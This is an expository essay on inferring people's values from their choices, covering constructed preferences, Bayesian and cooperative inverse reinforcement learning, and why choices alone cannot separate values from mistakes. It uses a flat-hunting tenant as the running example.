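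This limits what the agent can do with the accurate weights that Morris and colleagues' participants reported. Those participants were describing the weights they had used in a hundred side-by-side choices they had just made. If Anna rates listings one at a time, she may give little weight to "52 decibels at night", but she would care about it a good deal if the next listing had 38. The agent could learn her weights accurately from her ratings and still predict her choices badly.

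### Salmon, steak and frog legs

The experiments so far show that answers depend on the question. To explain how, a theory must describe what people know about their own values and how they use that knowledge. In *Rational inference of relative preferences*, Srivastava and Schrater (2012) built such a theory around a puzzle from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957). A diner who can have salmon or steak picks salmon. The waiter then mentions that frog legs are also available, and the diner switches to steak. If salmon and steak each have a fixed value, he has no reason to switch. But a restaurant that serves frog legs probably has a good chef, who is less likely to burn the steak.

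In the model, the diner never observes how much a dish is worth to him. He knows only which menus he has seen and which dish turned out best on each. He groups these menus into contexts, which are sets of dishes that tend to appear together. In the paper's example, he knows cheap restaurants, which serve salmon and steak, and upscale ones, which also serve frog legs. His experience gives salmon a score of 0.7 and steak 0.3 in cheap restaurants, and the reverse in upscale ones.

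He first uses Bayes' rule to work out which kind of restaurant he is in. A context becomes less likely with each dish on which it differs from the menu. If there are four possible dishes, each difference reduces the likelihood by a quarter. Suppose he starts with even odds. When he sees only salmon and steak, the cheap context has a likelihood of 1 and the upscale one 0.75, so the probability that the restaurant is cheap is 1/1.75, or 57%. Once he hears about the frog legs, the likelihoods swap and the probability falls to 43%.

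He then averages his experience over the two contexts. With p for the probability that the restaurant is cheap,

R(salmon) = 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p)
R(steak) = 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p).

He chooses the dish with the higher score. Before he hears about the frog legs, salmon scores 0.53 and steak 0.47. Afterwards, steak leads by the same margin. Srivastava and Schrater make the first choice more lopsided, because their diner considers only the cheap context until he hears about the frog legs. They picked the values 0.7 and 0.3 for illustration and did not estimate them from real diners.

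They also prove that their diner behaves like someone with an ordinary ranking if three conditions hold. Whenever two dishes appear together, the same one must win in every context. The winners must form a consistent order across contexts. Over an unlimited history, he must also have seen each dish without the other equally often. Under these conditions, the menus he has seen carry no useful information about value. In *Learning what to want* (Srivastava and Schrater, 2015), they use the same approach to explain all the major kinds of context effect in terms of a person's history of choices.

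The frog legs example is weaker evidence against a table of values than it first seems. If the table has separate entries for well-cooked steak, burnt steak and salmon, the diner's values stay the same and only his belief about which steak he would get changes. Anna's choice of the bright flat also depended on a belief, that the traffic stopped at ten. The diner has good reason to reverse his choice, but an observer who knows what he believes about the chef could still recover a stable preference.

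### Flats that are hard to compare

Natenzon's *Random Choice and Learning* (2019) presents a model called the Bayesian probit, in which every option has a fixed true value that the chooser doesn't know. At first, she expects all the options to be about equally good. She then gets a signal about each option, equal to its true value plus an error. She uses Bayes' rule to combine the signals with her initial expectations and chooses the option with the highest estimated value.

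The errors can be correlated. If two flats are on the same street and have the same layout, she may misjudge both in the same way, so the error largely cancels when she compares them. Write u and v for the true values of two flats, t for the precision of her signals and r for the correlation between their errors. With only these two flats to choose from, she picks the first with probability

Φ(√t × (u − v) / √(2(1 − r))),

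where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the first flat is worth 0.5 more and t is 1, she picks it 64% of the time when the errors are independent. When their correlation is 0.9, she picks it 87% of the time, although the difference in value is the same.

This explains the attraction effect, in which adding an option makes people more likely to choose a similar but clearly better one. Suppose Anna can't decide between a bright flat and a quiet one. The agent then offers a smaller but otherwise identical flat in the same building as the quiet one. She sees at once that the larger quiet flat is better than the smaller one, but she has learned nothing directly about the bright one.

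At the start, she considered all six possible rankings of the three flats equally likely. Three of them put the larger quiet flat above the smaller one. The larger quiet flat ranks first in two of those three, and the bright flat ranks first in the other. So she now considers the larger quiet flat twice as likely as the bright one to be the best. If her initial beliefs about each flat follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, her estimate for the larger quiet flat rises to 0.56, the smaller one falls to −0.56, and the bright one stays at 0.

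Random utility models rule this out, because the new flat has made her more likely to choose one of the old ones. Natenzon nonetheless shows that an analyst can recover stable preferences from choices like these, and illustrates the model with data on how frogs choose mates. As the signals become more precise, his chooser gets closer to picking what is best for her. *Fast then Slow* (Gaudeul and Crosetto, 2019) provides some support for this, reporting that the attraction effect is short-lived and disappears when people have time and incentives to revise their choices.

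The model's signals are right on average, but Anna's may not be. If she always underestimates how badly traffic will affect her sleep, looking at the bright flat for longer would only make her more certain of her mistake.

### Discovered and inherent preferences

Plott, whose experiments with Grether had confirmed preference reversals, later argued that such results reflect inexperience rather than a lack of preferences. Under his discovered preference hypothesis (1996), people have consistent preferences but need practice to discover them. At first, people respond impulsively. With repetition, feedback and real stakes, their choices come to reflect what they want. Eventually, people also take into account that others are choosing sensibly.

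In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1996), James Cox and Grether tested whether market experience had this effect. People priced bets of the Lichtenstein and Slovic kind in repeated auctions, and after five rounds their prices were largely consistent with their choices. But people in a repeated auction also find out what others are willing to pay. In *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* (2003), Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found that people's bids moved towards the prices they had seen in earlier rounds, so some of the consistency may come from people copying market prices. After a year of viewings, Anna would probably name a more consistent rent for a quiet flat, but perhaps only because she had learned what quiet flats cost.

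The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson objected to the construction account on other grounds. In *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), he argued that people also have inherent preferences, dispositions that exist before they encounter what satisfies them. Someone may be disposed to love a device that nobody has invented yet. Experiments on construction mostly ask people to make difficult trade-offs between options described in a few words or numbers, and seldom check whether people enjoy what they chose. A shop that adds a firmer pillow to its range may get more customers to buy the medium one, but the addition doesn't affect how comfortable they find it.

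James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne replied that people can have stable dispositions and still construct their preferences, partly out of those dispositions. This seems right, so Anna can have a preference in one sense and lack it in another. There may already be a fact about whether she will sleep badly above a main road, even if there is none about how many pounds a month a quiet bedroom is worth to her until someone asks.

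### Familiar goods and rare decisions

The table works best for things that people buy often and judge soon afterwards, such as coffee, and for choices where one option is much better. Snacks are familiar too, but many choices in the snack experiment were between items of similar value, and what someone wants from a snack depends on how hungry she is. Even with familiar goods, a table may predict choices well only when the options differ greatly in value.

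Construction matters more when people must price something they have never bought or trade off attributes that are hard to compare. How the options are presented also matters. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin (2014) found the attraction effect when attributes were written as numbers, but mostly not when people saw pictures of the options or tried them.

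Choosing a flat has some of both. Anna rarely does it, and light and quiet are hard to trade off, but she can walk around a flat and listen to the road. The agent could ask her to choose between flats and to name a rent for each, on several days, with and without a third flat on the list. If she ranks the bright flat first every time, she probably didn't make up the ranking to suit one of his questions, though she could still be wrong about how well she will sleep there.

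## How inverse reward learning reads a choice

Suppose Anna ranks the bright flat first every time the letting agent asks. He can use Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what she values from her choices and to judge how far he can trust the estimate. Each of the method's assumptions appears as a term in a formula, so it is easy to see where the method assumes that Anna knows her own values.

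### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Behaviour rarely singles out one reward function. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives the example of someone who keeps returning to one spot. Each time, chance either leaves him there or moves him to one of two other places, so the reward he wants could be in any of the three. The paper therefore assigns a probability to every candidate reward function instead of choosing one.

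The observer starts with a prior, which is the probability he gives each reward function R before he sees any behaviour. If he knows nothing about the person, he can spread it evenly. If he expects most things to make no difference to her, he can concentrate it near zero. He also needs a likelihood, which is the probability that she would have made the choices he saw if R were her reward function. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior,

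P(R | choices) ∝ P(choices | R) × P(R),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". For the likelihood, Ramachandran and Amir use the Boltzmann rule, extended to behaviour over time:

P(action | situation, R) ∝ exp(beta × Q(situation, action, R)).

Q is the action's expected total future reward, as measured by R. The likelihood of a whole record of behaviour is calculated as the product of the probabilities of the separate actions. This is valid only under the important assumption that the actions are independent of one another once R is fixed.

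Suppose the agent thinks the bright flat may be worth 1 more to Anna than the quiet one, the same, or 1 less, and he gives each possibility a probability of one third. At beta = 1, she would take the bright flat with probability 73%, 50% or 27% respectively. After she signs a lease for it, his posterior is 49%, 33% and 18%, which is a suitably small shift for a single choice.

Realistic problems have too many possible reward functions to list, so Ramachandran and Amir's program takes a random walk among them. At each step it tries a slightly different reward function. If the posterior is higher there, the program moves. If it is lower, the program moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old one. Over a long walk, it visits reward functions roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir also prove that choosing how to act requires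 only the average of the posterior, because the behaviour with the best expected result is the one that is best for the average reward function.

### Where the chooser has to know the reward

In this calculation, R is both what the observer wants to learn and what guides the person's choices, because the Q in her choice rule comes from R. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the expert they observe is trying to maximise reward according to R, is not exploring, and follows a fixed policy (a rule for what to do in each situation). In this model, the person's choices depart from her values only because of noise, whose size depends on beta.

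Tests of the method included two imperfect simulated experts. One learned by trial and error and was kept from quite reaching the best behaviour. The other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. In both cases the method recovered the rewards more accurately than an earlier algorithm by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. But both experts worked from the true rewards and made mistakes only in how to collect more of them.

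Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis criticised Ramachandran and Amir's choice of likelihood as ad hoc and probably the weakest point of the approach. In their own model, they put a probability distribution over policies between the reward and the action, conditional on the reward, and averaged over it. But in the version they worked out in detail, the policies for a given reward differ only in beta, so the person still knows her rewards.

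### A robot with a teacher

A more cooperative arrangement might seem to avoid the problem. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) objected that ordinary IRL treats the person as if she were alone. For example, someone who efficiently makes herself a coffee while a robot watches teaches it little about coffee. They proposed a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, which gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

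In their example, the human wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth theta to her, where theta is between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − theta. She goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose theta is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so alone, she would make two staples. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 to gain about 4. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever theta is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

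Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 random reward settings. Demonstrations designed to teach did better on all their measures than demonstrations that collected the most reward. Ordinary IRL is a special case of the game, in which the robot responds optimally to a human who acts as if nobody were watching.

However, the definition of the game describes the reward parameters as "only observed by" the human. She knows theta before the first move, while the robot has only a prior. Suppose instead that she thinks theta is 0.49, but a month of office work would show her that it is 0.8. She still makes one of each, as a good teacher should, and the robot makes 50 of each. That is worth 50 to her, while 90 paperclips would have been worth 72. Her teaching gave the robot an accurate estimate of what she believes about theta, but a robot that treats her as the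 authority on theta has no reason to check whether her belief is correct.

### Adding the self-estimate

The repair is simple to write down. If Anna chooses by her self-estimate, the likelihood has to pass through it:

P(choice | values) = sum over self-estimates of P(choice | self-estimate) × P(self-estimate | values).

The first factor is the standard choice model, with Anna's beliefs about her values in place of the values themselves. The second gives the probability that she holds each belief, given her actual values. The standard model is the special case in which her beliefs match her values with probability 1.

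Choice rules of this kind have begun to appear in the technical literature. In Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, for instance, one kind of chooser follows a running estimate of the reward, which the model keeps separate from the true reward and which approaches it over time. (A later section deals with people whose self-estimates improve.)

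When the observer sees several choices, he has to decide where the sum goes. If Anna carries one self-estimate through all of them, he works out the probability of the whole record under each self-estimate and then averages:

P(choices | values) = sum over self-estimates of P(self-estimate | values) × [P(choice 1 | self-estimate) × P(choice 2 | self-estimate) × …].

If she forms a new self-estimate every time she chooses, he averages separately for each choice and multiplies the results. The two calculations use the same terms and give the same result when there is only one choice.

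### Three picks of A

Suppose one of two flats, A and B, is better for Anna by 1. The observer thinks each is equally likely to be the better one, and beta is 1. Anna picks A three times.

Under the standard model, she picks the better flat with probability 0.731 each time. Three picks of A have probability 0.731³ = 0.391 if A is better and 0.269³ = 0.019 if B is. The observer should be 0.391/(0.391 + 0.019), or 95%, sure that A is better.

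Now suppose she has a 30% chance of a persistent error about which flat is better. She thinks throughout that the worse one is better by 1. Then

P(three picks of A | A better) = 0.7 × 0.391 + 0.3 × 0.019 = 0.279
P(three picks of A | B better) = 0.3 × 0.391 + 0.7 × 0.019 = 0.131,

and the observer should be only 68% sure. If the 30% error is instead drawn afresh at each choice, her chance of picking the better flat is 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.269 = 0.592 every time. Three picks of A then make him 75% sure.

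| Picks of A in a row | Standard model | 30% persistent error | 30% error drawn afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 59% | 59% |
| 3 | 95% | 68% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | just under 70% | 98% |

When Anna's error persists across picks, the observer's confidence that A is better can never pass 70%. With enough picks, the observer becomes certain that Anna *thinks* A is better, but she is right about that only 70% of the time, and more picks can't show whether she is right this time. An error that is fresh on each pick averages out like any other momentary noise.

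The difference affects what he should recommend. Under the standard model, A's expected advantage after three picks is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. With the persistent error it is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, and it can never exceed 0.4. If B's rent now falls by an amount worth 0.5 to Anna, an observer who uses the standard model still recommends A. One who allows for the persistent error recommends B, and would even if she had picked A a thousand times at the old rents.

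A single error rate for both flats is a simplification, because people may be more prone to one mistake than to the other. Choices that go against the more common mistake are better evidence than choices that agree with it. Suppose A is the bright flat on the main road, and tenants tend to underestimate traffic. If the quiet flat is better for Anna, she has a 50% chance of wrongly preferring the bright one. If the bright flat is better, she has only a 10% chance of wrongly preferring the quiet one. Three picks of the bright flat would make the observer 63% sure that it is better, while three picks of the quiet flat would make him 78% sure that the quiet one is better.

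The observer has to assume all these error rates before he can interpret Anna's choices. If he had assumed 50% in both directions, he would have learned nothing from her picks, and above 50% he would have had to count them as evidence against the flat she picked. He might estimate a rate from earlier clients who lived in both kinds of flat and told him how it went. He can't estimate it from her choices alone, for reasons the next section explains.

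### A commuter who takes the long way

Some researchers have built persistent deviations into their models, usually to predict what people will do. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a commuter who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but he takes route A four days running. If the observer already knows the commuter's goal, the Boltzmann rule still predicts on the fifth day, just as it did on the first, that he'll probably take B, because it treats his four trips by route A as unrelated mistakes.

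Laidlaw and Dragan apply the Boltzmann rule to whole policies instead. In their model, a person draws a policy once, with better policies more likely, and then sticks to it. Each trip is therefore evidence about the policy, so after four trips by route A the model predicts that the person will take it again. In *Overcooked*, a computer game in which two players cook soup together, the model predicted people's moves far more accurately than the standard rule did, and about as well as a model trained on much more data from people playing the game.

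As in the persistent case above, one draw governs many choices, but Laidlaw and Dragan fix the reward in advance. They hope that others will run their model backwards to infer rewards. An observer who tried this with the commuter, without knowing what he wants from his walk, couldn't tell from four trips by route A whether he has a bad habit or likes the canal on the way.

### Falling back on what most people like

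So far Anna has either been right about her values or had them backwards. A milder problem arises when she has little experience. If she doesn't know how much she will like something, she can sensibly start from how much people generally like it, and her choices then reflect this general expectation more than her own taste.

Suppose Anna would lose 4 units of value a year by living above traffic. She has heard that most people get used to it, and puts the loss for a typical tenant at 1. She has also spent two bad nights at a friend's place on a main road, which suggest a loss of 4. Two nights are not much to go on, so she gives them a weight of 0.2 and the general expectation a weight of 0.8:

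self-estimate = 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6.

If the bright flat is worth 2 more than the quiet one apart from the noise, she thinks it is better overall by 0.4, when it is actually worse by 2. At beta = 1 she picks it 60% of the time. Given enough of her choices, an observer who uses the standard model will conclude that traffic noise lowers a flat's value to her by 1.6.

Her friend Ben sleeps through anything, so his true loss is 0. If his own evidence is right and he uses the same weights, his self-estimate is 0.8. Anna and Ben differ by 4 in how much traffic harms them, but their choices suggest a difference of only 0.8. A letting agent who fits the standard model to inexperienced clients will infer that they all have rather similar tastes, close to what people in that city generally believe about main roads. If none of the clients had any experience, the agent would find no differences between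 them on this point.

He can correct for this if he knows the weights and the general expectation. For Anna, (1.6 − 0.8 × 1)/0.2 recovers her true loss of 4. But dividing by 0.2 also multiplies his errors by five, so if he misjudges her self-estimate by 0.3, he will be wrong about her loss by 1.5. For someone with no experience, the weight is 0, so he can't recover the loss this way.

Anna reasoned correctly, because this kind of averaging follows Bayes' rule. The chooser in Natenzon's model, who at first expects all options to be about equally good, does much the same. So even people who reason perfectly about themselves can mislead an observer who assumes they already know what they like.

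### Doughnuts, noodles and temptation

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) went further than most in replacing random noise with specific human failings. Their simulated people walk across a small grid map to eat at a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a doughnut shop.

One failing is to hold false beliefs, for example about which places are open. The other is time inconsistency, which means making plans and later abandoning them. Evans and colleagues model it with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, and a higher k means a more impatient person. If k = 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 to her today, so she takes $100 now instead. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today, and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so she plans to wait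 the extra day for the $110. On day 30 she again faces a choice between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, and she takes the $100.

A *naive* walker doesn't foresee that she will give in to temptation. She takes the shortest route to the café, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up in the doughnut shop. A *sophisticated* walker predicts that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

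The observer must jointly infer the walker's utilities, her beliefs, how steeply she discounts, whether she is naive or sophisticated, and how noisy her choices are. Under the model, the naive walker's path means that either her choices are very noisy or she gave in to temptation. If she was tempted, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not much more, because she gave in. Under Samuelson's rule, eating the doughnut would show that she prefers doughnuts to the café.

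In another version, the sophisticated walker's longer route passes the noodle shop, which is closed. If she firmly believed it was open, the best explanation of her path is that she loves noodles and settled for the café when she found the door locked. If she knew it was closed, her path is just as likely whether she loves or hates noodles, so it carries no information about that taste.

Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges. In one experiment, 120 people rated explanations of the two paths after seeing the walker choose the café on earlier trips. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 71 people explained a path in their own words, without knowing what the walker preferred or believed. For each path, their three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that scored highest in the model. Explanations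 based on false beliefs or plain preferences ranked above those based on time inconsistency.

The last comparison was the most direct test of preference inference. People saw a walker choose doughnuts on two trips and the café on one. The model put the probability that she preferred the café at 59%, whereas a model without time inconsistency would have inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 human judges, 54% chose the café. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement, but their margin of error is 7 percentage points, so the result is also compatible with an even split. The explanations support the model better. All three experiments measure accuracy against human judgement, a standard that Evans and colleagues recognise should be replaced. If people overlook a kind of mistake that others make, a model that matches their judgements will leave it out too.

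The main limitation for Anna's case is that the choice rule uses the walker's true utilities directly. The walker therefore can't be wrong about how much she would enjoy the noodles, though she can be wrong about whether the noodle shop is open and, if she is naive, about what she'll do when she smells the doughnuts.

### Wrong about the world, wrong about oneself

Most work on mistaken choosers concerns mistakes about the world. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) studies people who rate a robot's behaviour without understanding what the robot can do. In its example, a robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck on hardwood floors, so it stays out of the living room. An owner who doesn't know about this problem may give it a low rating. An observer who assumes she understands the robot might conclude that she dislikes what it did, when she would have approved if she had known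 why.

The method infers the owner's reward function and her beliefs about the robot together. In simulation and in a study where a coffee robot's appearance misled people about how it worked, it recovered preferences better than methods that assumed people understood the robot correctly. Those methods sometimes inferred the exact opposite of what people wanted.

When a person is unsure about the world, as opposed to wrong about it, their uncertainty can even help the observer. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is above some threshold, which depends on how bad the doctor thinks needless treatment is compared with a missed heart attack. A doctor with a 10% threshold and one with a 40% threshold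 act alike when the diagnosis is certain, so the observer learns nothing about their values from those cases. But if a patient has a 25% chance of a heart attack, only the first doctor treats her, and the observer can tell the two apart. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the observer can find a doctor's threshold to any desired precision by seeing enough borderline cases, but can't find it at all if every case is clear.

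The proof relies on the observer knowing the true probabilities, which might come from hospital records, and on the doctor having the right threshold in mind. If the doctor currently uses 40% but would set it at 30% after seeing what untreated heart attacks do to families, the doctor's choices in borderline cases will precisely reveal the 40%.

In the corrected likelihood, false beliefs about the world and false beliefs about oneself occupy the same position, between values and choice. In practice, they differ in what the observer can check. Anna may have taken the bright flat because she believed that the traffic stopped at ten. The letting agent can listen from the street at eleven, tell her what he heard and see whether she changes her mind. If she is wrong about how much the traffic will bother her, he has no comparable way to check.

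Whether Anna is wrong about herself or about the world depends partly on how he describes the outcomes. If the outcome is "a flat on a main road", she overvalues it and is wrong about herself. If the outcome is "waking at three, four nights a week", she may know how bad that is but fail to predict it, in which case she is wrong about the world, which includes her own sleep. He could keep redescribing the outcomes until the reward depended only on how satisfied she is, and then every mistake about herself would count as a false prediction.

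Redescribing the mistake is useful when it leads him to something he can observe, such as how often people in that building wake at night. If Anna knows she'll wake at three but wrongly thinks she won't mind, redescribing her mistake gives him nothing new to observe.

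## Why choices alone cannot separate values from mistakes

The letting agent can correct for Anna's mistakes about herself if he knows how likely she is to make them, but he can't learn that from her choices alone. Even if she makes no such mistakes, he has a simpler form of the same problem when he tries to measure how strongly she prefers one flat to another.

### Caring more or choosing more carefully

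Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability that Anna picks the bright flat depends only on beta times the difference in value. If the bright flat is worth 3 more to her and beta is 1, she picks it 95% of the time. If it is worth 1 more and beta is 3, the product is the same, so she still picks it 95% of the time. The agent therefore cannot determine, from any number of picks, whether she cares a lot and chooses carelessly or cares a little and chooses carefully.

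The same is true of whole courses of behaviour. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an observer who assumes the wrong beta still recovers the person's reward function, but multiplied by a constant. This does no harm if the agent only wants to rank flats for Anna, because the constant doesn't change her trade-offs. It matters when he compares people. If Anna and Ben want the same flat and Anna's choices are more consistent, he can't conclude that she would lose more by missing it.

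A reward model is a learned function that predicts which output people would prefer. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes a similar problem in reward models that estimate an average value for each answer and a spread around it. Doubling all the averages and spreads leaves every predicted comparison unchanged. The paper proposes adding two absolute judgements, each about whether an answer's value exceeds some fixed level. The two levels set the scale, provided they mean the same thing to everyone who judges.

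The formula also allows beta to be negative, which would mean that Anna tends to choose what is worse for her. If the *quiet* flat is worth 3 more to her and beta is −1, she picks the bright flat 95% of the time. Few people behave like this in general, but an observer can't learn that from choices alone.

### Any behaviour fits any values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that choices alone cannot separate values from mistakes. It models a person's behaviour with a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns her rewards into actions and includes her skill, habits and biases. A pair of p and R fits if applying p to R gives exactly what she does. The paper assumes that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so he has nothing left to learn by watching her.

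Their theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line, since there is always a planner that produces the behaviour regardless of the reward. Anna's search therefore fits a love of light, a love of quiet or a longing for a damp basement. Several of the pairs that fit are easy to describe:

| What Anna values | How she gets from values to actions |
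|---|---|
| Light, as the agent supposes | She picks what is best for her |
| The exact opposite | She picks what is worst for her |
| Doing whatever she in fact does | She takes the largest immediate reward |
| Nothing at all | She follows fixed habits |

Every pair of a planner p and a reward R has a reversed pair, −p and −R. The planner −p treats every reward as its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), and the two pairs predict the same behaviour everywhere.

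Armstrong and Mindermann add a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an assistant does for Anna, its shortfall under some reward function will be at least half the worst possible shortfall. The assistant can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits her behaviour.

### Is the simplest explanation the right one?

The natural reply is that it is absurd to suppose Anna always picks what is worst for her, and that observers should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function.

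An explanation of someone's behaviour combines a reward with a planner, which turns the reward into choices. A program that contains both needs only a short extra instruction to produce the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Adding "do this whatever the reward is" to that description gives the habit explanation, which is therefore about as short as an explanation can be. Reversing the intended explanation takes little more than two minus signs, one on the reward and one in the planner, so the reversed version is about as short as the original.

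They also argue that the intended explanation is longer than the habit explanation because it contains information that the behaviour doesn't. For example, it has to specify how much an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for wine and for chocolate, and count both shifts as mistakes. People disagree about such judgements across and within cultures, and sometimes disagree with their own earlier opinions.

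The argument about minus signs holds in any "reasonable" programming language, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". Someone could design a language in which the intended explanation is the single character 0. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. In principle, a small difference in length could therefore settle the sign of Anna's preferences. But that difference would come from how the language was designed, since a command for finding the smallest value is no harder to write than one for finding the largest.

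As Armstrong and Mindermann say, it is only a conjecture that the intended explanation is longer. Part of their evidence, which they call indicative but not a proof, is that philosophers and economists have failed to find a simple procedure for inferring values from behaviour. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity gives no good reason to reject the reversed explanation.

### What the observer has to add

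The theorem shows that an observer can't find Anna's preferences just by watching her behaviour and favouring short explanations. It doesn't show that her preferences are unknowable, or that all these explanations are equally plausible. The observer also needs a *normative assumption*, which is an assumption about which parts of behaviour express values and which are mistakes. The Boltzmann rule with a positive beta already contains one. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

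Despite the theorem, inverse reinforcement learning can be useful where such an assumption is reasonable. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model of route preferences, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, that improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Drivers make many trips and soon find out what a bad route is like, so it is fairly safe to assume their choices broadly reflect what they want.

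The theorem also covers only behaviour. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have guessed from his confidence that he has an even better hand. Her call is consistent with both explanations. Her reasoning would show which is right, but only to an observer who knew what each step in it represented.

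*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) concludes from the theorem that researchers must either assume a model of how people turn rewards into behaviour or learn one from data. But to learn one, they need cases in which they already know what the person wants, and the agent has none for Anna.

### An ordinary mistake

If Anna got everything backwards, she would seek out high rents and mould, and the agent can reasonably ignore that possibility. A persistent error is the same kind of reversal in a single trade-off, and people often make such errors.

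Anna chooses by v + e, where v is how much more the bright flat is worth to her and e is her error about that difference. At beta = 1, she picks the bright flat 73% of the time whenever v + e = 1. This happens if v = 1 and e = 0, but also if v = −1 and e = 2. Both explanations give any record of her choices the same probability, so even after a thousand picks, the agent's relative odds between them are the same as when he started.

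Observing more choices doesn't separate values from mistakes. Suppose a letting agent has seen so many choices from each client that he knows which of two flats each one *believes* is better, and 70% believe it is the bright one rather than the quiet one. Perhaps 70% would be happier in the bright flat and nobody is mistaken. Or perhaps only half would be happier there, but a tenth of them wrongly believe the quiet flat is better, and half of the other clients wrongly believe the bright one is. The share who believe the bright flat is better is still 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%, but now 30% of clients are wrong about themselves. The agent has measured one number but needs three: the share who would be happier in the bright flat and the error rate in each group.

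The explanation in which Anna values nothing also fits an everyday situation. If the letting site always lists the bright flat first and she has no settled view, she may be picking whatever is at the top.

### Better predictions from the wrong values

The true explanation of Anna's choices may never predict them better than the false ones do. Steinhardt and Evans explain why in a post about misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed choice model and how people really choose. Programs that learn from behaviour are trained to predict actions. Nobody observes the values behind those actions, so a program can get the values wrong and still predict the actions just as well.

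Someone might spend 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behavior correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes her real goal could be right every day, but if it gets small details of her plan wrong on two days, it scores only 98%. The first model therefore fits her choices better, but it fails badly when a shortcut to the goal appears, because it predicts that she will carry on with the boring task.

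The same thing can happen with Anna. Suppose the quiet flat is worth 1 more to her, but she overestimates the bright one by 2, so she picks the bright one 73 times in 100. The agent assumes that she judges the flats' worth to her correctly, and infers that the bright flat is worth 1 more. His colleague correctly believes that the quiet flat is worth 1 more, but underestimates her error at 1.5. The agent predicts that she will pick the bright flat 73% of the time, and the colleague predicts 62%. Anna's record is about 13 times as probable under the agent's model, even though he has her preference backwards.

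Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a woman who had nine days to finish a tedious task and left it until the last day. One model assumed that she chose optimally apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally did the work, its estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because it now treated her whole record as noise. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

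A richer model helps there because it includes the right mistake. Their harder case is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed. A model in which he values smoking predicts him well in many situations, including ones that never arise. Most people would still hesitate to say that an assistant serves Bob's values by offering him cigarettes. They hesitate because of what they know about addiction, and more data on when Bob smokes wouldn't supply that knowledge.

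### How much does a slightly wrong model matter?

No choice model describes people perfectly, so it matters a lot whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) presents one discouraging result and one encouraging result on this question.

The bad answer applies to continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any finite record of behaviour, there could be a person who acts almost exactly as the model assumes but whose values the observer gets badly wrong. Such a person is contrived, since she departs from the model only at the precise actions that happen to be in the record. The good answer is a bound,

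average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's real ones, and c measures how sharply her behaviour favours one reward over nearby ones. If the person and the model both meet this sharpness condition, halving D halves the bound. Hong and colleagues found the expected pattern in simulations of people who were impatient, misunderstood their surroundings or were still learning a task. They also found it with a program that imitated ten real people landing a spacecraft in a computer game. But they give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

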